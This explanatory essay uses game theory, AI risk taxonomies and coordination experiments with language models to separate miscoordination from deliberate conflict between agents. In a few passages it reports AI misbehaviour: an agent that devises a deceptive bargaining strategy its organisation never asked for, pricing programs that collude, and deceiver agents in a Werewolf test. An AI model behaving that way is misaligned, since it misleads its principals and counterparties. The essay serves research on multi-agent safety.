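# Telling miscoordination apart from deliberate conflict when interactions between agents fail

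## Why the same breakdown can have different causes

Interactions between people, firms, states or computer programs sometimes break down, meaning that they end in an outcome every party likes less than some other outcome they could have reached together. For example, two cars collide at a junction, or a negotiation ends without a deal though several deals would have suited both sides. The damage is usually obvious, but the cause often isn't, because the damage can look identical whether the parties expected different things of each other, one of them misunderstood the situation, or one wanted the other to suffer. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, supplies the usual vocabulary for telling these causes apart, and one small game is enough to introduce most of it.

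### One crash and its possible causes

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other on a narrow road. Each must choose whether to swerve or drive on ("dare") before seeing what the other does. The table gives the payoffs for every combination of choices, with the row driver's payoff first.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Dare | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

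A payoff is a number for how much an agent likes an outcome. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, it covers whatever the agent values, including someone else's welfare. Whether the game is Chicken depends only on the order of the four payoffs. Their sizes matter when an agent has to weigh the chance of a good result against the risk of a bad one.

An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other does. In Chicken, a driver's best response is to dare if the other swerves (4 rather than 3) and to swerve if the other dares (1 rather than 0). When every agent's choice is a best response to the others' choices, no agent gains by changing its own choice alone, and the choices form a Nash equilibrium. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and a third in which each driver randomly dares half the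 time. In the third, each driver can expect a payoff of only 2, and they crash in a quarter of their meetings, although neither is mistaken about how the other plays.

Economists use the Pareto frontier to judge whether an outcome is good, which is a separate question from whether it is stable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) places an outcome on the frontier when nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Three of the four outcomes in Chicken lie on the frontier, including the two where only one driver swerves. Only the crash, which is the worst outcome for both drivers, lies off it.

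Now take a driver that cares about its own payoff and is indifferent to the other's welfare. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the other driver swerving. Its expected payoffs are:

- from swerving, 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- from daring, 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

Daring has the higher expected payoff when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, which means when *p* is greater than 1/2. Suppose two such drivers meet and each believes that the other will swerve with probability 0.6. Each expects 2.4 from daring and 2.2 from swerving, so both dare and both get 0. The crash is a case of miscoordination, a breakdown that nobody chose, because neither driver wished the other harm and each took the better bet given a wrong belief about the other. If each had believed the probability was 0.4, both would have swerved with exactly the same goals, and an onlooker might have thought they were being considerate.

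The record of the crash shows only that both drivers dared and both got 0, and other explanations fit it equally well. A driver with a hostile preference, one that puts positive value on the other's loss, may dare whatever it expects the other to do, if the preference is strong enough. A driver that misread the table and thought a crash was worth 2 would also dare regardless, since 2 beats 1 and 4 beats 3. A driver may also have meant to swerve and slipped, which game theorists call the "trembling hand", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Reinhard Selten. Both drivers may even have swerved, and the experimenter's software logged something else.

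In the hostile case, two drivers who cared only about the gap between their scores would consider a crash just as good as both swerving, because the gap is zero either way. The crash would be a breakdown only in terms of points, not by the drivers' own preferences. Experimenters set the points, but they have to find out what the agents actually care about.

### What other games allow to go wrong

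Chicken is one of a few two-agent games that researchers use often, and each allows a different kind of breakdown.

In a pure coordination game, the agents only need to choose the same option. Two drivers don't care whether they both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if they choose differently. In a variant called Hi-lo, both agents get 10 if they match on one option and 1 if they match on the other. They can therefore also fail by both settling on the worse option, where neither gains by switching alone.

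The Stag Hunt adds risk. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two hunters who hunt stag together get 4 each, a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, but a hunter who doubts their partner enough will hunt hare, which leaves both worse off than if they had hunted stag together.

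Battle of the Sexes adds a disagreement about where to meet. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) describes two people who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet. They can end up apart either because each insisted on their own favourite or because each gave way to the other.

Raising the payoff for a crash from 0 to 2 in the Chicken table turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Daring, usually called "defecting" in this game, is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, so an indifferent agent defects regardless of its beliefs about the other. The breakdown, in which both defect, is now the only equilibrium, and each agent gets 2 when both could have had 3. The driver who misread the crash payoff thought it was playing this game.

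The Prisoner's Dilemma is often taken for a story about selfishness, but it can arise between agents who want nothing for themselves and mean each other no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two saints, one of whom wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogotá. An aid agency gives most if they nominate the same city and least if each nominates her own. Each saint still serves her own cause best by nominating her own city, so both end up with less for the hungry than they could have had.

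The contrast between Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma matters when interpreting tests of language-model agents. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) uses Chicken to measure a model's "willingness to escalate or concede" as the risk of mutual loss grows. But two models equally willing to escalate will play differently if one expects a timid opponent and the other a bold one.

In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests models on several of these games, both agents cooperate in 77% of the Chicken cases, apparently because the harm from a crash deters them. If the payoff from a crash is −10 instead of 0, a purely selfish driver should go straight only when more than 11/12 sure that the other will swerve. So agents may swerve often even if they have no concern for the other side.

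*GT-HarmBench* also reports that models that defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma show some tendency to defect in Chicken, and takes this as a sign that models differ in how they weigh individual against collective outcomes. The pattern counts against a different explanation, that these models defect only because they expect the other player to defect, since that expectation should make them swerve in Chicken. But a model may still fail to swerve because it treats every such story as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Most models also moved closer to equilibrium play when the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, so the wording of the task affects a model's choices too, presumably without changing its goals.

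The games also differ in how far the agents' interests agree. In a common-interest game, all agents rank the outcomes identically. Wanting the same thing is not enough for this, as Hammond and colleagues point out. Two agents who want the same prize have opposed interests if only one can win it, but common interests if they are teammates who can only win it together. Constant-sum games such as noughts and crosses are at the other extreme, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. Every outcome of such a game lies on the Pareto frontier, so a player can lose but no breakdown is possible.

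Mixed-motive games, in which interests partly agree and partly clash, lie between the two. Examples include Chicken, Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Strictly speaking, the Stag Hunt is also one, since each hunter would rather the other were the one left with nothing, though both like sharing the stag best. Many disputes that look constant-sum are actually mixed-motive. Two parties dividing a fixed sum have opposing interests in how it is split, but if fighting over it harms them both at all, they share an interest in not fighting.

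### Why the cause matters

Preventing another breakdown requires knowing what caused the last one, because a remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

A convention would have saved the two drivers whose beliefs were both 0.6. If the driver going uphill has right of way, the other expects her to dare and does best by swerving. Nobody has to enforce the rule, since following it is a best response once everyone expects it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a convention of cooperating doesn't work for indifferent agents, because each still gains by breaking it. They need a contract with a penalty. With the payoffs above, any fine of more than one point for defecting makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does. The old military practice of executing deserters follows the same reasoning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes redesigning institutions in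 this way as mechanism design.

A convention doesn't help the driver that misread the table, because that driver dares no matter what it expects the other to do. A fine of more than one point for daring would stop it, provided it read the fine correctly, but it would still believe that a crash is worth 2 points. Clearer instructions would correct the mistake, and the convention could then work. A convention may even help a driver that enjoys the other's loss to cause harm, because it lets that driver predict what the other will do. To stop this driver, its goals have to change or the penalty has to outweigh its enjoyment.

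Hammond and colleagues similarly separate remedies for AI systems by whether the agents share a goal. When they do, the proposed remedies are better communication, norms, and better models of the other agents. When goals differ, they include incentives, ways to establish trust, rules for governing agents, and more cooperative dispositions. A wrong diagnosis also leads to a wrong forecast, because Hammond and colleagues expect that failures between agents with the same goal will tend to shrink as AI systems become generally more capable, while conflicts between what the agents want and what would be good for all of them may do more damage.

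Recent tests of AI agents show that a plausible remedy can easily miss the cause of a failure. *CooperBench* (2026), which studies coding agents that work on the same software, includes cases in which both agents explicitly explain their plans to each other and their code still doesn't fit together. More communication might not have helped, because the agents already had the information and failed to use it. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of several agents working on computers, even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fail more than 58% of closing actions, and they frequently forget to release a lock on a shared resource. This shuts other agents out just as effectively as keeping the lock on purpose. Retaliating against an agent that forgot would punish it for a mistake and might start a real conflict.

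We can mostly sort the causes by asking whether an agent chose the breakdown and whether it valued the other's loss. Either can be true without the other. The drivers at 0.6 neither chose the crash nor wanted the other hurt. Two agents that defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing how it will end, are in deliberate conflict without any hostility. A spiteful driver that rams the other has both chosen the breakdown and valued the loss. A spiteful driver may also crash by accident when it meant to swerve, and then its spite doesn't explain the crash.

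Choice is the harder of the two to identify, because the driver at 0.6 did accept a 40% chance of a crash. A rough test is to ask what the agent would have done had it known the other's choice. That driver would have swerved and got 1 instead of 0, while the defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma would still have defected. The test works less well for two hunters who both go after hares, since neither would have switched on learning the other's choice. For them it is better to ask whether each would have cooperated if sure that the other would, and both would then have hunted stag.

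*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives an example in which a dozen AI agents request a licence to the same content at the same moment. The creator's agent takes this as a sign of high demand and raises the price, the buyers' agents refuse, and the negotiations deadlock. The paper treats this as miscoordination, a harm that no single agent intends, and that may well be right. But the refusal could also be deliberate, without any ill will. If the new price was more than the licence was worth to a buyer, and the buyer believed that no lower price was on offer, then its agent preferred no deal to the deal it thought it could get. The log of offers would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what each agent believed the other would accept.

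A single episode seldom contains enough information to tell these causes apart, and it can also make people seem more cooperative than they are. People who play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in the laboratory tend to cooperate at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to habit, because most such dilemmas in everyday life recur with the same people. After some rounds, the players learn to defect. An experimenter who stopped after the first round would have thought them more cooperative than their later play showed.

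## How AI risk taxonomies separate miscoordination from conflict

Researchers who catalogue AI risks also separate miscoordination from conflict, but they draw the line in different places. If two negotiators both ask for too much and leave with nothing, the failure is conflict under one scheme and miscoordination under another. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects which failures we should expect to disappear as AI systems improve.

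### Sorting failures by the agents' goals

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree. If people want cooperation and don't get it, the failure is miscoordination when the agents have the same objectives, and conflict when their objectives only partly agree. A third category, collusion, covers agents that cooperate when people want them to compete, such as pricing programs that keep prices high together.

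In this scheme, agents miscoordinate when they have "a mutual and clear objective" but can't fit their behaviour together to achieve it. Since they rank the outcomes identically, some outcome is best for all of them, and they have miscoordinated to the extent that they fall short of it. Two agents who both choose the worse option in Hi-lo have therefore miscoordinated, even though their choices match.

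Agents with different objectives share no single best outcome, so Hammond and colleagues define conflict using the Pareto frontier. Any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the frontier is a conflict, including wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a shared natural resource. They note in a footnote that other people often use "conflict" more narrowly, and say they chose the word to distinguish these failures from miscoordination. Their use of the word doesn't imply that anybody fought or wanted to. The two drivers in Chicken who crashed because each expected the other to swerve were in conflict by this definition, since each wanted to drive straight while the other swerved.

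The boundary between miscoordination and conflict is imprecise. Hammond and colleagues treat agents as having common interests if their objectives are approximately the same, and give the example of two self-driving cars on one road. Each car might gain a little from a risky overtaking manoeuvre, but both would lose far more in a collision, so Hammond and colleagues class a crash as miscoordination. They don't say how much larger the shared loss must be than the individual gain. They also write of "miscoordination in mixed-motive settings", which would be a kind of conflict under their own definitions.

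They expect that miscoordination will tend to shrink as AI systems improve, while conflict may not. This expectation depends on the difference in goals. Agents that want the same thing and can talk have an easy solution, because one can announce what it will do and the others can follow. The leader has no reason to lie, and the followers have no reason to deviate. Miscoordination remains where the agents have no time to talk or can't share what they know, for reasons such as privacy. Negotiators with different goals have a harder problem. A bigger demand brings a bigger gain if the other side accepts but makes refusal more likely, and a cleverer negotiator still faces that trade-off.

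### Sorting failures by how they come about

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask why intelligent, rational agents would ever end up in a "costly conflict", their term for a breakdown. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.)

Their answer takes the form of a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back through the conditions that could produce it. In outline, it has these branches:

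- The conflict isn't costly by the agents' own standards. They have conflict-seeking preferences, such as spite or a taste for risk, and no available outcome suits all of them better than fighting.
- The conflict is costly by the agents' own standards.
  - It can occur in equilibrium. Either the agents have private information that they can't or won't disclose, or they can't credibly commit to a settlement.
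  - It can't occur in equilibrium. The agents have miscoordinated, because at least one of them was acting on a wrong expectation of what the others would do.

"In equilibrium" here means that each agent knows how the others will behave, apart from whatever they keep private, and responds as well as it can. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is in equilibrium, but a crash between two drivers who each expected the other to swerve is not.

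This distinction affects which remedies work. If agents can make binding promises and prove what they know, they can remove the causes that operate in equilibrium. Those abilities don't reduce spite, and they don't prevent miscoordination on their own, because agents can still bind themselves to incompatible promises.

Clifton and colleagues believe that their classification is exhaustive for rational agents, meaning agents that maximise expected utility by weighing payoffs by their probabilities, as the drivers in Chicken did. Much of the argument for this is easy to reconstruct. If a costly failure isn't an equilibrium, at least one agent could have done better by choosing differently, given how the others behaved. Since that agent chose the best option by its own estimate, it must have misjudged the others, which is miscoordination.

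Suppose the breakdown is an equilibrium, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents know everything relevant about each other. If they could make binding conditional promises, each could sign a contract to cooperate if the other signs and defect otherwise. If both sign, each gets 3 points, while an agent that refuses gets at most 2. Agents who can't reach the better outcome must therefore lack the means to make such promises. If they don't know everything relevant about each other, the obstacle is private information, because they may not know which contract the other would accept.

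The categories overlap, though. Two hunters in the Stag Hunt who both go after hare are in equilibrium, so on a strict reading they haven't miscoordinated. The same sort of contract would get them to hunt stag, which suggests that their problem is an inability to commit. But confidence in each other would also be enough, which it wouldn't be in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Chicken's third equilibrium is similarly hard to classify, because the drivers sometimes crash although neither is wrong about how the other plays.

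The list also seems to miss some cases. Suppose two firms sensibly invest in a joint project and it fails through bad luck. Both would rather have kept their money, although neither hid anything, lacked a binding contract or misjudged the other. This meets the definition of costly conflict because Clifton and colleagues judge efficiency after the event. Judging it by the firms' prospects beforehand would exclude this case, and that change seems harmless.

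A more serious gap concerns agents who disagree about the facts. Suppose two states can fight over territory worth 100, fighting would lose each of them 10, and each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 gives both of them 60, so they fight. The winner ends up with 90 and the loser with −10. Both would have done better with a 95–5 split in the winner's favour. If each state is confident because of weapons that only it knows about, the cause is private information. But they may have seen the same evidence and started from different assumptions, and then neither has anything to disclose. Economists often exclude this second case by assuming that rational agents with the same information hold the same beliefs. Expected-utility maximisation alone doesn't require that, so the claim to be exhaustive depends on this extra assumption.

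### Four breakdowns under both schemes

The differences are easier to see with particular cases.

| Case | Hammond and colleagues | Clifton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two drivers used to opposite sides of the road collide | Miscoordination | Miscoordination |
| Two negotiators each demand 60 of 100 and get nothing | Conflict | Miscoordination, if each expected the other to accept 40 |
| A state attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger | Conflict | Inability to commit |
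| An agent pays to hurt another | Conflict, if some available outcome suited both better | Conflict-seeking preferences |

The drivers are the easy case because they have the same goal, and each keeps to the side that would have been safe if the other had learned the same rule.

The negotiators' failure is classified differently in the two schemes. Suppose each negotiator gets what they asked for if the demands total 100 or less, and both get nothing otherwise. A 60–40 split is an equilibrium whichever of them gets the 60, but each negotiator demanded 60, following the equilibrium that favors them. The failure is therefore miscoordination for Clifton and colleagues, but conflict for Hammond and colleagues, because each negotiator wants the larger share. Hammond and colleagues also describe inconsistent demands on a resource as a possible cause of conflict. If each negotiator had asked for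 60 because they misjudged how badly the other needed a deal, the cause in the fault tree would be private information, but the failure would still be conflict in the scheme based on goals.

In the preventive attack, the rising state might promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would hold it to that promise later, so the declining state attacks while it still has the advantage. This inability to commit is central to the political scientist James Fearon's theory of war. The attack can happen even if neither state is mistaken about what the other will do. Both schemes treat it as a different kind of failure from the drivers' collision, but only the fault tree separates it from other breakdowns between parties with different goals.

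Under Hammond and colleagues' definition, whether an agent's choice to hurt another at its own expense counts as conflict can depend on whether outcomes are measured in points or by the agents' actual preferences. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make another lose 5, and it values each point the other loses at half a point of its own. Attacking is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 to it. If the only alternative is to leave the other alone, the attack is on the Pareto frontier when measured by preferences, because the attacker prefers it, so it doesn't count as conflict. It does count as conflict when measured in points, because both agents lose points.

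Suppose the victim can buy the attacker off with 3 points. The attacker values this at 4.5, counting both its own gain and the victim's loss, and the victim loses 3 instead of 5. Both prefer the deal to the attack, so the attack now lies off the frontier by either measure. But the spiteful attacker now also has a commitment problem, because attacking would still add 1.5 after it has been paid. The victim therefore has no reason to pay unless the attacker can bind itself not to attack.

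These differences arise because Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want, while Clifton and colleagues sort them mainly by what prevented agreement. The schemes are more compatible than their labels make them look, because Hammond and colleagues also discuss private information and commitment problems. They treat these as "risk factors", conditions that can lead to failures whether or not the agents share a goal, and they include agents' incompetence and vulnerabilities in the same category. The fault tree leaves out agents that misread their instructions or fail to carry out their plans, because its agents are rational and don't make such mistakes.

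Confusing the two vocabularies leads to bad forecasts. Hammond and colleagues attribute bargaining failures to strategic incentives and don't expect them to fade as AI systems improve. A reader who thinks the negotiators miscoordinated, and who has read that miscoordination should fade with better systems, may conclude that bargaining failures will fade too. In the fault tree, miscoordination is one of the causes that remain after agents have learned to make binding promises and prove what they know.

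### Miscoordination as a faulty handoff

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for the Australian government that groups deployments of AI agents by who governs the agents. Where one organisation controls them all, the framework uses "miscoordination" in yet another sense, mostly for a faulty handoff, in which one agent acts on a wrong interpretation of what another knew or meant.

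In Reid and colleagues' example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on accurately but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as travellers usually are, and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. They recommend that agents hand over work on a form with fixed fields, because a blank field would have prompted the booking agent to ask for the missing details.

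Reid and colleagues use the word to cover some failures that have little to do with coordination, such as an agent sending out incorrect information or acting inconsistently with its own stated reasoning. These are competence failures that happen to affect a second agent. Deceptive bargaining, collusion and the overuse of shared resources among agents that work for organisations with different interests fall into a separate category of "strategic and incentive failures".

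Faulty handoffs can still occur between such organisations. Two companies' agents may exchange a form with a field called "deadline" that means something different to each company, and neither notices because the form looks complete. If one company then delivers later than the other expected, the other could easily mistake the delay for bad faith.

The framework's last setting is the open internet, where agents meet strangers that nobody vouches for. Reid and colleagues argue that agents there can no longer tell miscoordination from adversarial behaviour. They cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of the games, though the sides would be roughly even among competent human players. This shows that agents are poor at spotting a hidden enemy, but not how often they would take an honest mistake for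 an attack, which is the error that could start a needless conflict.

### Whether a taxonomy should ask about intention

None of these schemes classifies failures mainly by intention. In the goal-based scheme, the negotiators who miscalculated and the state that attacked knowingly both count as being in conflict. The fault tree separates those two, but its private-information category can include both a negotiator who gambled that the other side would give in and a state that chose war because it believed it would win. Even when an agent has conflict-seeking preferences, they may not be why a particular breakdown happened.

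There are good reasons to include intention. An agent that caused a breakdown on purpose will probably do it again in the same circumstances, and may work around a safeguard that would have stopped an accident. Blame and legal liability also depend partly on intention.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to reliably establish an AI system's intentions, or in some cases whether it has any. Hammond and colleagues raise this about collusion, where simple trading programs can learn to keep prices high without their developers intending it. Reid and colleagues write of agents "negotiating" and "colluding", but explain that these terms describe patterns of behaviour and don't imply intent. It may also be unclear whose intention should count. In one failure they describe, an agent develops a deceptive bargaining strategy while running, which the organisation it works for neither asked for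 nor knows about. The deception serves the agent's task, but the organisation may have sincerely promised to deal fairly.

The objection seems right for a list of risks drawn up before anything has gone wrong. A designer can't classify the intention behind a choice that no agent has made yet, but can find out whether two agents share a goal, what each will know and whether they can make binding promises, and can add safeguards accordingly.

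Leaving intention out is a bigger problem after a breakdown, and investigators can test for part of it without settling whether AI systems have intentions. They can rerun the negotiation, tell one agent in advance that the other will demand 60, and see whether the informed agent now asks for 40. If it understands the rules and still demands 60, it is accepting a breakdown it can foresee.

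## Incompatible conventions

Unlike the negotiators who each demanded 60, the drivers from countries that drive on opposite sides of the road both want to avoid a crash. They collide because each follows their own country's rule.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of such rules in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a pattern of behaviour is a convention in a group if almost everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it if the others do. There must also be an alternative that members would have preferred to follow if everyone else had. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. British drivers keep left by convention, because they would rather keep right if everybody else did. They would stay out of ditches whatever the others did, so that isn't a convention.

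Once a group of drivers happens to settle on one side of the road, every meeting within the group confirms what its members expect. They don't find out that their rule fails with drivers who learned to use the other side until the two groups meet.

AI agents can learn incompatible conventions when they are trained separately. Many learn a game through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. According to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), this often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents that trained together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn, at random, to swerve either left or right. Robots from the same training run always agree on the side, but in cross-play, where robots from different runs are paired, they crash half the time.

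### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to show how training for the best score with a familiar partner can ruin the score with a stranger. Two agents each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers have no labels that both agents can see, so the agents can't both choose "the first one".

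Two agents that trained together can settle on the same lever and score 1 every time. If each trained with a different partner, they match only one time in ten, for an expected score of 0.1, which is no better than choosing at random.

Now suppose that one of the ten levers pays 0.9 instead of 1. Self-play training that works properly never settles on this lever, because a pair that trains together can do better with any of the other nine. Two separately trained agents then match with probability 1/9. If both had chosen the 0.9 lever, they would have been certain to match, because only one lever has that payoff.

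| What both agents do | Score in self-play | Expected score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Settle on some lever that pays 1 | 1 | 1/9, or about 0.11 |
| Take the lever that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The odd lever is a good choice only if the stranger might choose it too. Let *q* be the probability that the stranger chooses it, and suppose that otherwise the stranger picks one of the other nine at random. The odd lever then has an expected score of 0.9*q*, and any other lever has (1 − *q*)/9. The odd lever is better when *q* is above 1/9.1, or about 11%, so an agent can prefer it without being confident that the stranger will choose it. But if the stranger was certainly trained by ordinary self-play, *q* is 0 and the odd lever scores nothing. Hu and colleagues assume that the stranger's designers also prepared it for meeting strangers.

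The other-play training method randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game for each partner. Always choosing the third lever then stops working, because the partner's third lever is a different one. In the lever game, agents trained this way learned to take the 0.9 lever and scored 0.9 both with their training partners and with new ones.

Hu and colleagues also tried the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Twelve agents trained by an existing self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.52 with one another. For example, one agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Adding other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost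 unchanged, at 23.93.

Hanabi is a useful test because it rules out deliberate conflict and lack of skill as explanations for failure. All the players share one score, and the agents were trained only to raise it, so they had no reason to hurt each other. Their near-perfect self-play scores show that they could play the game.

Researchers can easily forget to check that agents do well in self-play before interpreting their cross-play scores. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) first excludes agents that do badly in self-play, because a low cross-play score might otherwise only mean that some agents were bad at the game. It then pairs agents whose software differs in its details, which is closer to meeting a real stranger than pairing two runs of the same program.

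### Models taught different traffic rules

Hammond and colleagues ran a similar test with language models on a simulated two-lane road. They fine-tuned (trained further on examples) one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to follow US rules by moving right for an emergency vehicle, and another to follow Indian rules by moving left. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described each scene in words, and the two fine-tuned models then chose actions such as "move to right lane" as an ambulance approached from behind. A run counted as a failure if their moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

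The two fine-tuned models failed in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for two GPT-3.5 models without the special training. If the runs were independent, the uncertainty ranges for these failure rates are roughly 63–88% and 1–17%. These ranges are far apart, so something about the fine-tuning clearly made the pair worse.

Incompatible rules are the natural explanation, but Hammond and colleagues do not report the comparison needed to establish it. Fine-tuning might also have made each model worse at handling emergencies in general. Pairing models trained on the same rules, US with US and Indian with Indian, would test this. If those pairs rarely blocked the ambulance, the difference in rules would be the cause.

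It is also unclear whether the models were following conventions in Lewis's sense. A driver who follows a convention of moving right would still move left if they learned that the other car was about to move left. A model that has only memorised "move right" might not, in which case telling it about the other car's plans wouldn't help.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is simple and may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the 77.5% failure rate is weak evidence of how often current models would fail. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that two models from the same developer can become incompatible through further training that seems sensible for each model separately.

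### Newer models and "natural" conventions

Current language models have read about many of the same human conventions. This might help them work with strangers, but the evidence is mixed.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. They share all gains and losses. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light on Bob's side without losing points, leave it off, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. She can also end the game, which earns 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns 0.5.

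Alice and Bob score 10 points if they agree on what the light means and lose 10 if they don't. "On means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, so a stranger could be using either. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, because it takes 5 off the score of 10. If *p* is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, signalling has an expected score of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is more than 5 only when *p* is above 75%. With no shared convention, *p* is about half, so Alice should remove the wall.

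The models often signalled anyway. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for the cat, which worked when it played with itself. In one game with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Gemini acknowledged in its written reasoning that neither meaning was inherently better, but still used its usual one. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that the "natural convention" was for "on" to mean dog. Transcripts like these are useful evidence of miscoordination because they show both players trying to help, with each treating its own arbitrary choice as the obvious one.

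Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs to play the game, and found similar clashes. Some programs put both pairs of words in alphabetical order, at least loosely, and matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and matched "cat" with "off". Even an agreed rule of alphabetical order could fail across languages, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

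But some of the failures had nothing to do with different conventions. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 when playing with a copy of itself, and 53% of those games ended in a coordination failure. Several models tended to switch on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. This looks more like a competence failure than a clash of conventions, a difference that cross-play alone wouldn't have revealed.

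Self-play can also be the harder test, because a rule that works with strangers can fail between copies of the same agent. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two Waymo self-driving cars at a narrow passage, each hesitating to let the other go first. Giving way works well with assertive human drivers, but it causes a deadlock when both cars do it, because one needs to go first while the other waits.

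Results from Hanabi are more encouraging. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models and formed mixed teams from two of them, xAI's Grok-3-mini and OpenAI's o4-mini. In the version of the game that required players to keep track of past hints themselves, all-Grok-3-mini teams averaged 14.9 points and all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini player and the rest o4-mini scored in between. The mixed teams would probably have scored lower than both if the models' conventions had clashed badly. Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it covers only one pair of models. But in a smaller version of Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues found that most failures came from mismatched conventions, such as one player assuming that every hinted card was meant to be played.

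### How conventions form and how they change

Language models can also develop new conventions by interacting. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of a model in a population and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, and both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five interactions and didn't know it belonged to a larger population. Even so, each population settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also settled on a single letter.

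Which letter won depended partly on chance, but some letters won more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Individual preferences only partly explain this. In trials with two letters, populations of agents that showed no preference on their first move still tended to settle on one letter more often than the other, because small differences in how agents responded to early successes and failures added up. Testing agents one at a time would therefore not reliably predict which convention a population will adopt, or whether it will match another population's.

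Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. When there were few of them, the original population kept its convention, and the two groups kept failing to coordinate with each other. Once there were enough of them, the whole population switched. Fewer were needed when the population's convention was the letter it favoured less. Repeated contact can therefore repair a clash, but only if some agents adapt, and a large group has little reason to adapt if it rarely meets agents with the other convention.

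Hayler and colleagues' repeated version of the cat-and-dog game shows how two players can repair a clash between themselves. Over ten rounds, a pair that always pays to reveal the answer scores 50. A pair that guesses once and then sticks to whatever meaning the first result establishes would average 90. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 and pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 83. They still averaged 82 and 77 in a harder version that hid which signal each of Alice's buttons produced, so they could not have relied on a prior naming habit. But each pair was two copies of the same model, and different models might take longer to settle on a meaning.

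A shared rule can help agents coordinate without any practice. Hayler and colleagues told models to avoid actions that relied on an arbitrary convention. In the one-round game, Alice consistently removed the wall, and even pairs of different models scored the safe 5 points. The same rule did harm in the ten-round game, where the agents kept giving up points for the safe option and scored about 50. It also made Grok 4.1 Fast fail more often in a game where two players had to take turns crossing a fragile bridge, because each waited for the other to go first.

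### A group that harms outsiders

Agents with incompatible conventions typically score high in self-play and low in cross-play, where both sides lose. The losses shrink when the agents play repeatedly and can adapt, or when they get a suitable shared rule. Most of this pattern can also appear when members of a group cooperate with each other and deliberately harm outsiders.

Suppose the members of one group always choose the same lever in the lever game and score 1 with each other. When they play with outsiders, both sides score 0. The group may have a different convention, or it may be avoiding the outsiders' lever on purpose. The gap between self-play and cross-play is the same either way.

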